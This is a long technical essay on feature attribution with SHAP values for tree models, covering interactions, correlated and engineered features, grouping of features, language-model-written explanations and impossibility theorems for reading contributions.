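Whether two features interact depends on the output scale. In the earlier insurance example, a young city driver pays 720 dollars, a young country driver 600, an older city driver 480 and an older country driver 400. Measured against the older country driver, the interaction between youth and city is 720 − 600 − 480 + 400 = 40 dollars. If we use the logarithm of the premium instead, the interaction is zero. The kidney model's interaction is in log-odds, so it is an effect beyond what we would get by multiplying the two measurements' separate effects on the odds.

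### Effects of three or more features

Interactions don't have to stop at pairs. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, work with a full decomposition of the model, which has a term for every group of features:

$$f(x) = f_\varnothing + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \dots + f_{1\dots M}(x).$$

To find the term for a group, one takes the expected output when the whole group is known and subtracts everything that its smaller subgroups already account for. The tree's terms at A = B = 1 are the four 25s in the table. Bordt and von Luxburg show that the Shapley value of a feature is

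$$\phi_i = f_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j} f_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{M} f_{1\dots M},$$

where each sum covers the groups that include $i$. A feature gets all of its own main effect, half of every pair effect it takes part in, a third of every three-way effect, and so on. Game theorists already had this formula for a single game. Bordt and von Luxburg connect it to the functions that make up a model, and it explains Kumar and colleagues' example in one step. A product of independent features that average zero has only the last term, so each feature gets $1/M$ of it.

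The formula also shows that different models can have identical SHAP values for a case, so a reader can't tell from one set of values whether the model consists of main effects or of complicated interactions. A feature can even get zero because its effects cancel. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the output is $10x_1x_2 - 5x_1$. When both are +1, the output is 5. The main effect of $x_1$ is −5 and its half of the joint effect is +5, so its contribution is zero. But changing $x_1$ to −1 would change the output from 5 to −5. So although the missingness condition guarantees zero for a feature that never matters, a zero contribution doesn't show that a feature never matters.

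Measuring interactions only between pairs causes a similar problem when three features act together. Suppose a model multiplies three independent features that each average zero, and the product is 60. The only real effect is the three-way interaction. Each feature's SHAP value is 20, and the SHAP interaction values give every pair a joint effect of 30 and every feature a main effect of −10. These add up to 60, as they must, but a reader would see three negative main effects in a model that has no main effects.

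Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model contains no interactions among more than $n$ features, an explanation with terms for groups of up to $n$ features recovers the model's own terms exactly. Ordinary SHAP values are the case $n = 1$, so for a model without interactions, each contribution equals the feature's own term in the model. The theorem requires either the interventional treatment of unknown features or independent features.

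### Interactions that come from correlation

That last condition matters because correlated features can produce apparent interactions. Take the earlier data in which A and B tend to occur together: 40% of cases have both, 40% have neither, and 10% have each one alone. The joint effect at A = B = 1 then depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Joint effect in the tree | Joint effect in the formula |
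|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +40 | 0 |
| Path-dependent, A at the root | +10 | −22.5 |
| True conditional expectation | −20 | −45 |
| Hoeffding decomposition | +10 | 0 |

(For the path-dependent row, the formula is a tree with four leaves.) The formula has no interaction, but two of the methods report a large negative one. With conditional expectations, A alone gets credit for much of B's effect, so B adds less when it is included. The negative number measures how much information the two features share in the data.

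*InstaSHAP* (2025) describes this kind of redundancy in data about the tree species that cover plots of land. Altitude and soil type matter most, but some soils occur only at low altitudes and others only at high ones. One-feature SHAP contributions couldn't represent the resulting pattern accurately, whereas a simple additive model with a few interaction terms could.

The last row of the table uses the Hoeffding decomposition, which was later extended to correlated features. It allows a joint term only for what main effects can't capture, so the formula has no joint term. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) gives a way to estimate this decomposition for tree ensembles from a sample of data. Bénard points out that one model has many possible decompositions, each with its own interpretation. In his experiments,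 the decomposition behind TreeExplainer's values came close to Hoeffding's, but it was noisier, and its main effects could be mixed with interactions.

### What current software computes

shapiq, an open-source Python package, computes interactions of any order for the common types of tree ensemble. Its documentation gives the example of a random forest trained on data in which the outcome is one feature plus twice the product of two others. For the case shown, the interaction between the two multiplied features comes out more than ten times as large as one between unrelated features.

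The package offers several rules for folding higher-order effects into the terms it reports. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that, under the same conditions as before, three such rules agree once the reported order is high enough to cover the model's interactions. Below that order they can differ, so a study that reports interactions should name the rule it used.

By default, shapiq computes only ordinary Shapley values, not interactions, and uses the path-dependent mode. A user who asks for interactions without changing the mode could therefore get the interaction value of −22.5 in the table for a purely additive model.

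Interactions are becoming faster to compute. The original method runs the TreeExplainer algorithm twice for every feature, which multiplies the running time by the number of features. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Yu, 2026) presents the algorithm that shapiq now uses in its path-dependent mode. On 12 XGBoost benchmarks, this algorithm computed pairwise interactions 3.8 to 58 times faster than the existing method on an ordinary processor, and higher-order interactions up to 1,200 times faster.

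### How much of a real model is interaction?

Readers could ignore interactions between features if they were always tiny. Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, measured the size of these interactions on 35 standard regression tasks. Their models combine smooth curves instead of trees, which makes an exact decomposition easy to compute. In the median task, main effects accounted for 95% of the variance of the predictions, pairs of features for 5.7%, and larger groups for 0.8%.

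These shares make interactions look smaller than they are, because variance squares the size of each effect. An effect with 6% of the variance of the main effects is about a quarter of their typical size. Removing interactions with a small share of the variance can also make a model much less accurate. When Cheon and colleagues removed all interactions among three or more features, the test error rose by a median of 4.1%, but on four tasks it rose by between 252% and 1,981%. In a model of the noise from an aircraft wing section, main and pair effects explained 84% of the variance, yet removing the rest tripled the error, from 1.10 to 3.41 decibels.

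In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) reports much higher figures for trees themselves. Interactions made up 42% to 76% of the explained effect in random forests and two kinds of boosted trees on six datasets. Oh's measure averages the absolute difference between a feature's effect on its own and its effect alongside the rest of the case. By this measure, interaction is 50% of A's effect in the small tree at A = B = 1, while it is a third of the same model by variance. Oh's figures also come from only ten test cases per model. Oh acknowledges that because trees predict in steps, single comparisons can show differences even for features that the data combine additively. Taking absolute values prevents this noise from cancelling out. So 42% to 76% probably overstates real interaction, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that trees are nearly additive.

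A model with more interaction between features isn't always more accurate. On four datasets, Bordt and von Luxburg compared an additive model, boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar past cases. On the more complex datasets, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the additive model. But the nearest-neighbour classifier, which had a very high degree of interaction, tended to be less accurate than the additive model.

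### The same interaction value, opposite logic

Even a correct interaction value leaves open how the features work together. Oh gives the example of two rules with two features, each of which is high half the time. One rule outputs 1 if *either* is high, and the case has both high. The other outputs 1 only if *both* are high, and the case has the first high and the second low. The joint effect is −0.25 in both situations:

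- Either: 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25
- Both: 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25

Each feature is enough on its own under the "either" rule, but under the "both" rule the low feature prevents the high one from having any effect. A patient who wants to change the outcome needs to know which rule applies.

Oh's remedy is to label each feature, for example as "standalone", "amplified", "redundant" or "gated" (switched off). A program assigns the label by comparing the feature's effect alone, its effect in context, and the effect of all the other features. In random forests trained on four real datasets, 45% to 57% of pairs of entries with nearly equal SHAP values had different labels. For example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 in two wines, but it acted on its own in one, while other features amplified its effect in the other. These percentages depend on Oh's thresholds and cover only the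 entries with a clear label, about a quarter of the total. A classifier given only the SHAP value predicted the label correctly 37% of the time, worse than always choosing the most common label (47%). Adding the main and interaction parts raised its accuracy to 76%.

In a model of medical insurance charges, smoking had the largest effect of any feature. Interactions with other features increased this effect by about 7,200 dollars on average for smokers with a body mass index of 30 or more, and reduced it by about 8,800 dollars for those with a lower index. A single contribution for smoking combines these interactions with the effect smoking has on its own.

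### Too many terms to read

Including larger groups of features multiplies the number of terms. The mortality model has 79 features, which form 3,081 pairs and 79,079 groups of three. The kidney model's 333 features form 55,278 pairs. Most of these terms are close to zero, and software can sort them by size, but someone still has to decide how many to show and what to do with the rest. A pair effect fits on one coloured map, while a three-way effect needs a series of maps. The effects of large groups are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on a checkerboard pattern in which only one group of features has an effect. They could estimate a three-way effect precisely, but doing the same for a seven-way effect would have needed a prohibitive number of samples. With too few samples, false effects of smaller groups appeared.

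The full decomposition can also be much longer than necessary. Kovalerchuk and colleagues' example of an explainable model was a rule with three conditions, $x_1 > 5$, $x_2 < 7$ and $x_3 > 10$. Suppose the rule outputs 100 when all three hold and 0 otherwise, and each condition holds independently half the time. For a case that meets all three, the decomposition has eight terms, each equal to 12.5: a base value, three main effects, three pair effects and one three-way effect. With ten conditions, there would be 1,024 equal terms of about 0.1. An expert can read the rule in one line and see that failing any condition makes the output zero.

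## Do the feature names carry meaning in the domain?

The features in the TreeExplainer diagram have names that doctors know. But Kovalerchuk and colleagues point out that models may also use highly engineered features, such as a sum of cube roots of vital signs, which may have no medical meaning. A breakdown still lists such a feature by name and assigns it a contribution, as it does for any other feature.

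### Readable to whom?

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, list the properties that make a feature useful in an explanation. These are the main ones for people who care about the domain more than the model:

| Property | Requirement | Example that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | uses words or codes that the reader knows | "x12" or "M_miss_DOB" |
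| Human-worded | has the wording the reader would naturally use | "gender is male: TRUE" for "gender: male" |
| Understandable | refers to a real-world quantity one can reason about | the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | has a believable connection to the outcome | a missing date of birth, as a sign of low risk |
| Trackable | leads back to the raw data | an estimated value that looks like a measured one |
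| Simulatable | lets the reader recompute the value | "test grades over time", which could be a slope or a difference |

Developers usually want to see the features as the model receives them, including the rescaled ones. But doctors, social workers and the people affected by their decisions usually need the properties in the table.

The list comes from five projects, one of them in child welfare, where social workers decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A linear model with over 400 features gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20, and the social workers saw the score and the feature contributions together. Although people had chosen the features by hand and named them in ordinary language, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from the model or the type of explanation. One expert saw that missing dates of birth for two parents significantly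 lowered the risk score, and couldn't imagine why that would be protective.

The expert understood the name but had no reason to believe that a gap in the records makes a child safer. The gap may stand for something else, such as little earlier contact between the family and the agency, but the breakdown can't confirm this. Features with ordinary names can also stand for something else. In the Danish coronavirus study, the number of ordered medicines probably reflects how ill a patient already was. In a well-known pneumonia model, asthma lowered the predicted risk because asthma patients got more intensive care.

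Zytek and colleagues report experience from projects, not a controlled comparison, and there is little other research on the question. They reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features. Only 30 included any definition or measure, and only one measured interpretability directly in a user study.

### Transformations that can and cannot be undone

Some unreadable features are easy to replace with readable ones. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) proves that a smooth, reversible transformation of a feature leaves its Shapley value unchanged, as long as the model still computes the same outputs. If a model uses the cube root of the heart rate, a patient with a heart rate of 64 has a feature value of 4. Software can display "heart rate: 64" instead of "cube root of heart rate: 4" and keep the same contribution.

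Relabelling doesn't help when a feature is the sum of the cube roots of heart rate and systolic pressure. A heart rate of 64 and a pressure of 125, which are typical of a healthy adult, give 4 + 5 = 9. A heart rate of 125 and a pressure of 64 also give 9, but that patient may be in shock. Because the feature has the same value for both patients, its contribution can't be read as a statement about heart rate or blood pressure, whatever the feature is called.

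Features computed from other features also cause problems in the interventional mode. Kumar and colleagues describe a model that uses $X_1$, $X_2$ and their product. When the product is unknown, the method substitutes a value that almost never equals $X_1X_2$, so nearly every substitution produces an impossible case, whereas correlated features produce one only sometimes. With height, weight and body mass index, the method could combine a height of 1.75 m and a weight of 70 kg with someone else's index of 39, although the correct index is 23.

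*Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents software that converts contributions from the model's features into contributions from more readable ones. For a model of Californian house prices, the usual output shows a median income of 1.23 and separate contributions for latitude and longitude, while the converted version shows an income of $34,231 and a neighbourhood, San Bruno. The paper's text swaps the coordinates, giving an impossible latitude of −122.41, and an estate agent would be even less likely to notice such a mistake.

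Grouping values into ranges discards information. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept an income model fixed and replaced each person's age with the median age of one of 12 equal ranges. For one person, the size of age's contribution fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and its rank fell from first to fifth. They warn that a lender could use this to hide a model's reliance on age. In another test, merging White and Asian people, or White and Black people, into one category could reduce the contribution of race to nearly zero, although the chart would still label the feature "race".

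In the age experiment in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026), the contribution of age changes because grouping ages into ranges gives the fixed model a different input. In one version with three ranges, everyone aged 44 to 90 became 67. Patel shows that for KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP that works by sampling, this grouping is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model for a person with a different age, against background data with different ages.

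Patel used a random forest and 120 people from an American income dataset. The age contribution changed by more than KernelSHAP's sampling noise in all six versions, but the ranking of the features hardly changed. The large drops in rank that Hwang and colleagues found can therefore happen, but not with every model and dataset.

### One category, many columns

Many models accept only numbers, so developers often split a category into one yes-or-no column per value, which they call *one-hot encoding*. In Patel's data, occupation would become 15 columns, each with its own contribution. The breakdown of a prediction for a bus driver could then include a contribution for not being a nurse.

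Hwang and colleagues give the example of a smoking feature split into two columns, "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no". The breakdown may credit a non-smoker's low cancer risk to both columns, even though they record the same fact, or it may give nearly all the credit to one of them.

In the interventional mode, splitting occupation into separate columns creates more impossible cases. If the method compares a nurse with a bus driver and substitutes one column at a time, it runs the model on a person with both occupations and a person with neither.

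Hwang and colleagues add up the columns' contributions to get one for race, and Seldon's *TreeSHAP*, a version of TreeExplainer in the Alibi package, has an option to do the same. But Amoukou and colleagues show that the sum generally differs from the Shapley value of the original category. In one of their examples, the sign of the sum changed with the encoding and was often the opposite of the category's own sign. An example with two copies of one feature shows how this can happen.

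### An extra name changes the numbers

Suppose that knowing A alone adds 10 to the expected output, knowing B alone adds 20, and knowing both adds 50. A adds 10 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 20. B adds 20 or 40, so its contribution is 30.

Now add a feature C that is an exact copy of B. Whoever knows B also knows C, so under conditional expectations the second copy adds nothing. Kumar and colleagues derive the new contributions. If $\Delta(A, B)$ is what A adds once B is known, and $\Delta(A, \varnothing)$ is what A adds when nothing is known, then

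$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}\Delta(A,\varnothing) + \tfrac{2}{3}\Delta(A,B) = \tfrac{10}{3} + \tfrac{60}{3} \approx 23.3,$$

$$\phi_B = \phi_C = \tfrac{1}{3}\Delta(B,\varnothing) + \tfrac{1}{6}\Delta(B,A) = \tfrac{20}{3} + \tfrac{40}{6} \approx 13.3.$$

| Features in the list | A | Each copy of B | All copies of B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| A, B and C | 23.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
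| A and ten copies of B | 28.2 | 2.2 | 21.8 |

A now ranks first, although C adds no information about the case and the output is the same. B and C together also get less than B did before C was added. This happens because A and B have a joint effect of 50 − 10 − 20 = 20, which goes to the feature that completes the pair. With two features, A completes it in half of the orders. With three, A comes after at least one of the copies in two thirds of the orders, so it gets two thirds of the 20. If A and B had no joint effect, A would keep its 10 and the copies would share B's 20.

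Kumar and colleagues apply this to fairness audits. If B is a protected feature and C is a harmless-looking feature that always matches it, an auditor who lists only B reports a contribution of 30 for B, while an auditor who lists both reports 13.3 for B.

One proposed solution uses causal knowledge. If B is known to cause C, the method uses only orders in which B comes before C, and C gets zero. Kumar and colleagues write that A and B then keep their old values. But if the three remaining orders count equally, A comes first in only one of them, so A gets 23.3 and B gets 26.7.

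TreeExplainer assigns zero to a copy of a feature if the trees never test it. But if C is a copy of B, half of the trees may use B and the other half C. Suppose each tree on its own would assign 20 to A and 30 to whichever copy it uses. An ensemble that averages these trees then assigns 20 to A and 15 each to B and C. B and C still add up to 30, but A moves from second place to first.

### Adding contributions within a group

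The alternative is to treat the group as a single player from the start, rather than add its features' contributions afterwards. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) uses the ordinary Shapley formula with groups in place of features. With A as one player and the pair B and C as the other, the pair adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average, 30, whereas the separate contributions of B and C summed to 26.7. A's value returns to 20.

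The *Owen value* averages only over orders in which a group's members join consecutively. In the example, it gives B and C 15 each, and these contributions do add up to 30. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* recommends the Owen value for split categories and calls adding up the ordinary Shapley values "a common misconception".

Jullum and colleagues prove that the sum and the group's own value are equal if two conditions hold:

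- The model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group.
- The features in each group are independent of those in the other groups.

They note that real data rarely meet these conditions, but the conditions are stricter than necessary. If all the features are independent, an interaction between one feature in the group and one outside it doesn't make the group's value differ from the sum of its members' values, because the feature in the group gets half of the joint effect whether it is scored alone or as part of the group. The two values can differ when several members of the group interact together with a feature outside it. In the earlier example, where the product of three independent features came to 60, each feature contributed 20. Two of them add up to 40, but scored as a group they get 30.

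Correlation between groups also makes the two values differ. In simulations with ten features, Jullum and colleagues found that the gap in linear models grew with the correlation, while interactions between pairs of features from different groups had no noticeable effect on it. In a second set of models, which used curves instead of straight lines, they found a large gap even when the features were independent. The two values should have been equal in that case, because the interactions again involved only pairs. The gap was probably an error from estimating the expected outputs with random samples.

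A reader can always add up the contributions of a group of features, since the total for the whole breakdown stays correct, but the sum shouldn't be presented as the contribution the group would have had as one feature. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum, partly because it takes longer to compute. That reason doesn't hold for trees, where TreeExplainer computes the separate contributions quickly.

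When features are grouped, the group's name needs a meaning too. Jullum and colleagues explain a model of car insurance claims with 23 features in three groups: personal information, track record and car information. One customer had ten penalty points and had lost his licence within the past seven years, and his track record clearly raised the predicted risk. "Personal information" is much vaguer, because it includes income, gender, distance to work and the number of children who drive. A customer who learns that it raised her predicted risk can't tell whether her commute or her gender was the cause. Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that grouping can hide individual contributions and suggest trying several groupings of the same features.

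### Latent SHAP

Some models have no readable features at all. An image classifier receives pixels, and nobody can reconstruct the pixels from a description such as "smiling, wearing earrings". Latent SHAP, which Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Latent SHAP*, introduced, needs only a translation in the other direction, from the model's inputs to readable features. It works roughly as follows:

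1. Create many variations of the case by mixing its raw inputs with those of background cases, and record the model's output for each.
2. Translate every variation into readable features.
3. For each combination of readable features that the Shapley formula needs, estimate the output from the variations with the most similar descriptions.
4. Compute Shapley values for the readable features from these estimates.

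In a controlled test, Bitton and colleagues used a simple classifier with eight artificial features and a reversible translation, which let them compute the correct contributions directly and compare them with the translated ones. With 200 background cases and no noise, the average cosine similarity between the two sets was 0.93, where 1 means the same proportions. With a little noise in the translation, it fell to between 0.78 and 0.9. The "readable" features were principal components, which are weighted mixtures of all the original features, and Zytek and colleagues give these as an example of *unreadable* features. The test therefore supports the arithmetic but can't show that the result helps a reader.

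Bitton and colleagues also explained a network that predicts whether a celebrity's photo counts as attractive, using a second network to detect 39 traits. As evidence, they point out that traits correlated with attractiveness in the data, such as heavy makeup, got matching contributions. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because makeup would also get credit if the classifier responded to studio lighting and people with heavy makeup were more often photographed in a studio. Lighting could get no credit if it wasn't among the 39 traits. The results also depended on the amount of background data. For one face, high cheekbones had the seventh-largest contribution with 50 background cases but wasn't in the top nine with 150.

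The journal version, *Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations* (Malach, Meiseles and colleagues, 2025), adds a second controlled test on dSprites, a collection of simple computer-drawn shapes. It also applies the method to images, text and cybersecurity. These applications have no reversible translation, so there is no correct answer to compare the contributions with.

### Turning contributions into prose

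A language model can replace the chart with sentences. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) presents a Python package that sends SHAP values and plots to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The developer can add plain names for the features, descriptions with units and codes, background on the model's purpose, the language, and whether the reader is an expert. These additions address several of the problems in the table above, for example by specifying what "sex: 1" means. The package also includes fixed instructions, partly because the language model's output had sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the case at hand.

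Dwiyanti and colleagues tried the package on a model that detects liver disease from blood tests. Five laypeople and two doctors rated three versions from 1 to 5:

| Version | Laypeople | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP plot only | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Plot with generic text | 2.64 | 3.9 |
| Plot with ContextualSHAP text | 3.28 | 4.2 |

The authors call these results preliminary. The ratings measure how clear the explanations felt, but nobody tested whether the participants had understood the model correctly, which would take a different kind of experiment. The laypeople's confidence that they had understood the model's reasoning rose from 1.6 to 3.8, which would be a problem if the text was wrong.

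One sentence in the sample text shows how the text can go beyond its evidence. It concerns GGT, a liver enzyme, and combines three kinds of statement:

- The patient's GGT is 392.2 and contributes +0.20. This comes from the data and the breakdown.
- A high level can indicate liver or bile duct problems. This is general medical knowledge, which a doctor can check in a textbook.
- The cause may be alcohol use. No feature records drinking, so this is a guess about the patient. The dataset consists of blood donors and people with hepatitis C, which offers another explanation.

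All three have the same confident tone, and a layperson can't tell them apart. Marking each statement with its source would help. Another check is to reverse the sign of a contribution and ask the language model for the text again. If it explains the false number just as fluently, its fluency isn't evidence for the true one. The expert in the child welfare project refused to invent a reason why missing dates of birth should protect a child, but a language model would probably supply one if asked.

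A stricter check is to ask the expert before she sees the model's answer. Kovalerchuk and colleagues describe a 2001 project in which a radiologist first wrote down classification rules in her own terms, such as "high" and "large". A program separately derived rules from the data, and the expert then compared the two sets to decide whether to accept the program's. A liver specialist could write down which blood tests should affect the risk, and in which direction, before looking at any contributions. She would presumably list a high GGT as raising it. If a contribution contradicts her list, either the model or the list needs rechecking, and any explanation thought of afterwards needs its own evidence.

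## What can a reader conclude about the model from a correct breakdown?

People often ask for an explanation because they want a different result next time. Kumar and colleagues use a model with one feature to show how a correct contribution can send them the wrong way. The model is

$$f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2,$$

and $x$ has a standard normal distribution, so its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The average output is then 0. A person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, and the only feature contributes all of it, +2. She sees that her $x$ is above average and that it raised her score, so she may try to raise it further. But the score peaks at $x = 1$. It would fall to 1.75 at $x = 1.5$ and to 1 at $x = 2$.

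People with $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ both score 1, so $x$ contributes +1 for both. One of them should raise $x$ and the other should lower it.

A better comparison group doesn't solve this. Kumar and colleagues point out that even if the base value is the model's output for a person with the desired result, the effect of copying one of that person's features is just one of the terms that the Shapley formula averages. For example, the small tree predicts 100 if A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise. If an applicant with neither is compared with one who has both, each feature contributes −50. Yet no change to her features would raise her prediction by 50. Acquiring only one of them would leave it at 0, and acquiring both would raise it to 100.

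### Changing the input and changing the world

Three questions are easy to confuse here, and each needs a different method:

| Question | Way to answer it |
|---|---|
| How much credit does this feature get for the gap between the output and the base value? | a breakdown |
| What would the model predict if this input were different? | running the model again |
| What would happen to the person if this fact about them changed? | a trial or a causal study |

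In the Danish coronavirus study, patients with many ordered medicines had a higher predicted risk of death. Cancelling a patient's prescriptions would probably lower the prediction, but it could well raise her actual risk. A person's characteristics also tend to change together. Someone who loses weight usually also has a smaller waist and lower blood pressure, so rerunning the model with only the weight changed gives a prediction for a person who is unlikely to exist.

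Even the order of the contributions may depend on chance in training. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be all three of faithful to the model, stable and complete. If A and B carry nearly the same information, there can be two equally good models, one that relies more on A and one that relies more on B. A faithful ranking puts A first for one model and B first for the other, so it isn't stable. Leaving A and B unranked makes the ranking incomplete. If a doctor reads that waist size mattered more than body mass index, the order may therefore reflect only which of two similar measures the model came to rely on more in training.

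### The impossibility theorem

The quadratic example might be a rare exception. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper that *PNAS* published in 2024, prove that it isn't. They imagine a reader who wants to choose between two hypotheses about how the output behaves when one feature moves a little from its present value, for example that it rises or that it falls. The reader may use any rule that turns the contributions into a verdict. The rule's sensitivity and specificity are its chances of being right under each hypothesis, in the worst case over all the models that fit that hypothesis. The theorem is

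$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip, which ignores the contributions, already achieves equality. The result holds under these conditions:

- The contributions add up to the output minus the average output. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature also gets the contribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP values meet both requirements.
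- The feature can take values some way beyond the small range in question, and some of the background data lie there.
- The set of possible models is rich enough. For each behaviour in question, it must include models that behave that way near the case and follow other straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this.

The proof constructs two models that give a feature the same contribution but differ in the property the reader wants to know. Suppose a lender's score depends only on income, and an applicant who earns 30,000 dollars scores 50. In one model the score rises with income around 30,000, and in the other it falls. The contribution of income is 50 minus the average score in the background data. That average also depends on people who earn 10,000 or 200,000, and one can set their scores so that the average is 40 in both models. Income then contributes +10 in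 both, so no rule can distinguish the models from that contribution alone. With other scores for the distant incomes, the contribution could be any other number.

The theorem, as worded, does not cover decision trees because they predict in steps instead of sloping lines. But the lender example works just as well with a step up or a step down near 30,000, so trees have the same problem.

A worst-case theorem does not show how often contributions mislead in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also average over very simple models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, under a mild condition on the background data, the contribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. For example, if $n = 2$ and the background averages are 0 for $x$ and ¾ for $x^2$, the contribution is $a/4 - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs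 differ when $a$ is between ½ and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, with ten neural networks for each. One task was to tell whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it. The other was to tell whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP values did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as taking the slope of the output, sometimes did much better on tables but not on images.

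The result for raising and lowering is weaker evidence than it looks. In that test, a large positive contribution was read as a sign that raising the feature helps. But in a linear model the contribution is $\beta(x - \mu)$, which is negative for everyone below the average even if $\beta$ is positive. The test would therefore fail about half the time on a linear model too, although a reader who knows $x$ and $\mu$ could recover $\beta$ exactly by dividing the contribution by $x - \mu$. This objection doesn't apply to the sensitivity task, which used only the size of the contributions, and the results there were just as poor.

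Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to run the model many times with slightly different inputs. If the output can't change faster than a known rate $L$, then $n$ random trials within a distance $\delta$ detect a change of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials are enough for a 92% chance of detection. The cost grows quickly if several features may change at once, and ten features need about 20,000 trials. For one feature of a tree ensemble, no sampling is necessary. The output can change only at the thresholds in the model file, so one run between each pair of neighbouring thresholds gives the complete curve.

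### When an explanation narrows down the model

A reader may also want to know whether an explanation reveals anything substantial about the model beyond the prediction itself. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study this question in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with the set $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the reader considers possible. The prediction for a case $x_0$ lets the reader discard every model that predicts something else for that case, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation then lets the reader discard the remaining models that would have a different explanation, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$.

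Suppose a reader knows that a model has two features, A and B, that behave like independent fair coins, and that it outputs 100 when A = B = 1. The breakdown 100 = 25 + 37.5 + 37.5 then determines the other three outputs up to a single unknown number $c$. The output must be $c$ if only A or only B is 1, and $-2c$ if neither is. The small tree has $c = 0$, and the additive formula with the same breakdown has $c = 25$. If the reader also knows that outputs are percentages and can't be negative, $c$ must be 0, and the reader can work out the entire model from the breakdown.

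With larger sets of models, the explanation may rule out some of them and still leave almost every behaviour possible. Günther and colleagues therefore measure how flexible the remaining set is. One draws $n$ random cases, labels each +1 or −1 by a coin flip, and finds the model in the set that matches these meaningless labels best. The average quality of the match is the set's *Rademacher complexity*:

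$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right],$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the label of case $x_i$. A set that can match any labels is so flexible that the reader knows nothing about how the model treats other cases. An explanation is *informative* if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$.

By this definition, SHAP values are not informative when the model could be any decision tree, however deep, with outputs between −1 and 1. The proof covers the interventional mode and continuous features. In this setting, the SHAP values for $x_0$ depend only on the model's average output and its outputs on the hybrids, which share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A random sample of other cases almost never includes one that shares a feature value with $x_0$. A deep tree can put each sampled case in its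 own tiny leaf and output that case's random label there. These leaves contain no hybrids and take up almost no space, so the rest of the tree can still produce the required SHAP values. Trees with those SHAP values can therefore match random labels as well as trees in general can.

The same argument works for sums of one-feature functions if those functions are trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values then give each feature's term at $x_0$, relative to the term's average, but they don't limit the term's value at other points.

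For trees of limited depth, however, SHAP values are informative, provided the sample is large enough. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves. If the tree needs all of them to match the labels of the sampled cases, those labels largely determine its average output. The breakdown also fixes the average output, because its base value is that average. For some labels the two averages conflict, so no tree with the given breakdown can match those labels.

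A developer could thus make a breakdown informative by disclosing the maximum depth of the tree. The developer could instead disclose a grid of thresholds between which the output is constant, since Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are informative for models on a known grid. They also suggest guaranteeing that the explanation changes only slowly in a region around the case. They prove that this works for explanations based on slopes, but give no such proof for SHAP.

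Any reduction in complexity, however small, is enough for a breakdown to count as "informative". An ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 6, rewritten as a single tree, could have a depth of up to 6,000. The proof for shallow trees would then need at least $2^{6000}$ sampled cases. Disclosing the depth limit would technically make the breakdown informative, but readers would learn nothing useful about the model.

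The definition is too strict in another respect. A correct interventional breakdown is informative even without such disclosures, although Günther and colleagues conclude that without them "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from current explanations. The breakdown gives the reader the base value, and only features that the model uses can have nonzero contributions. An auditor who finds that race has a nonzero contribution has therefore learned that the model uses race, which is important even if $R_n$ stays the same.

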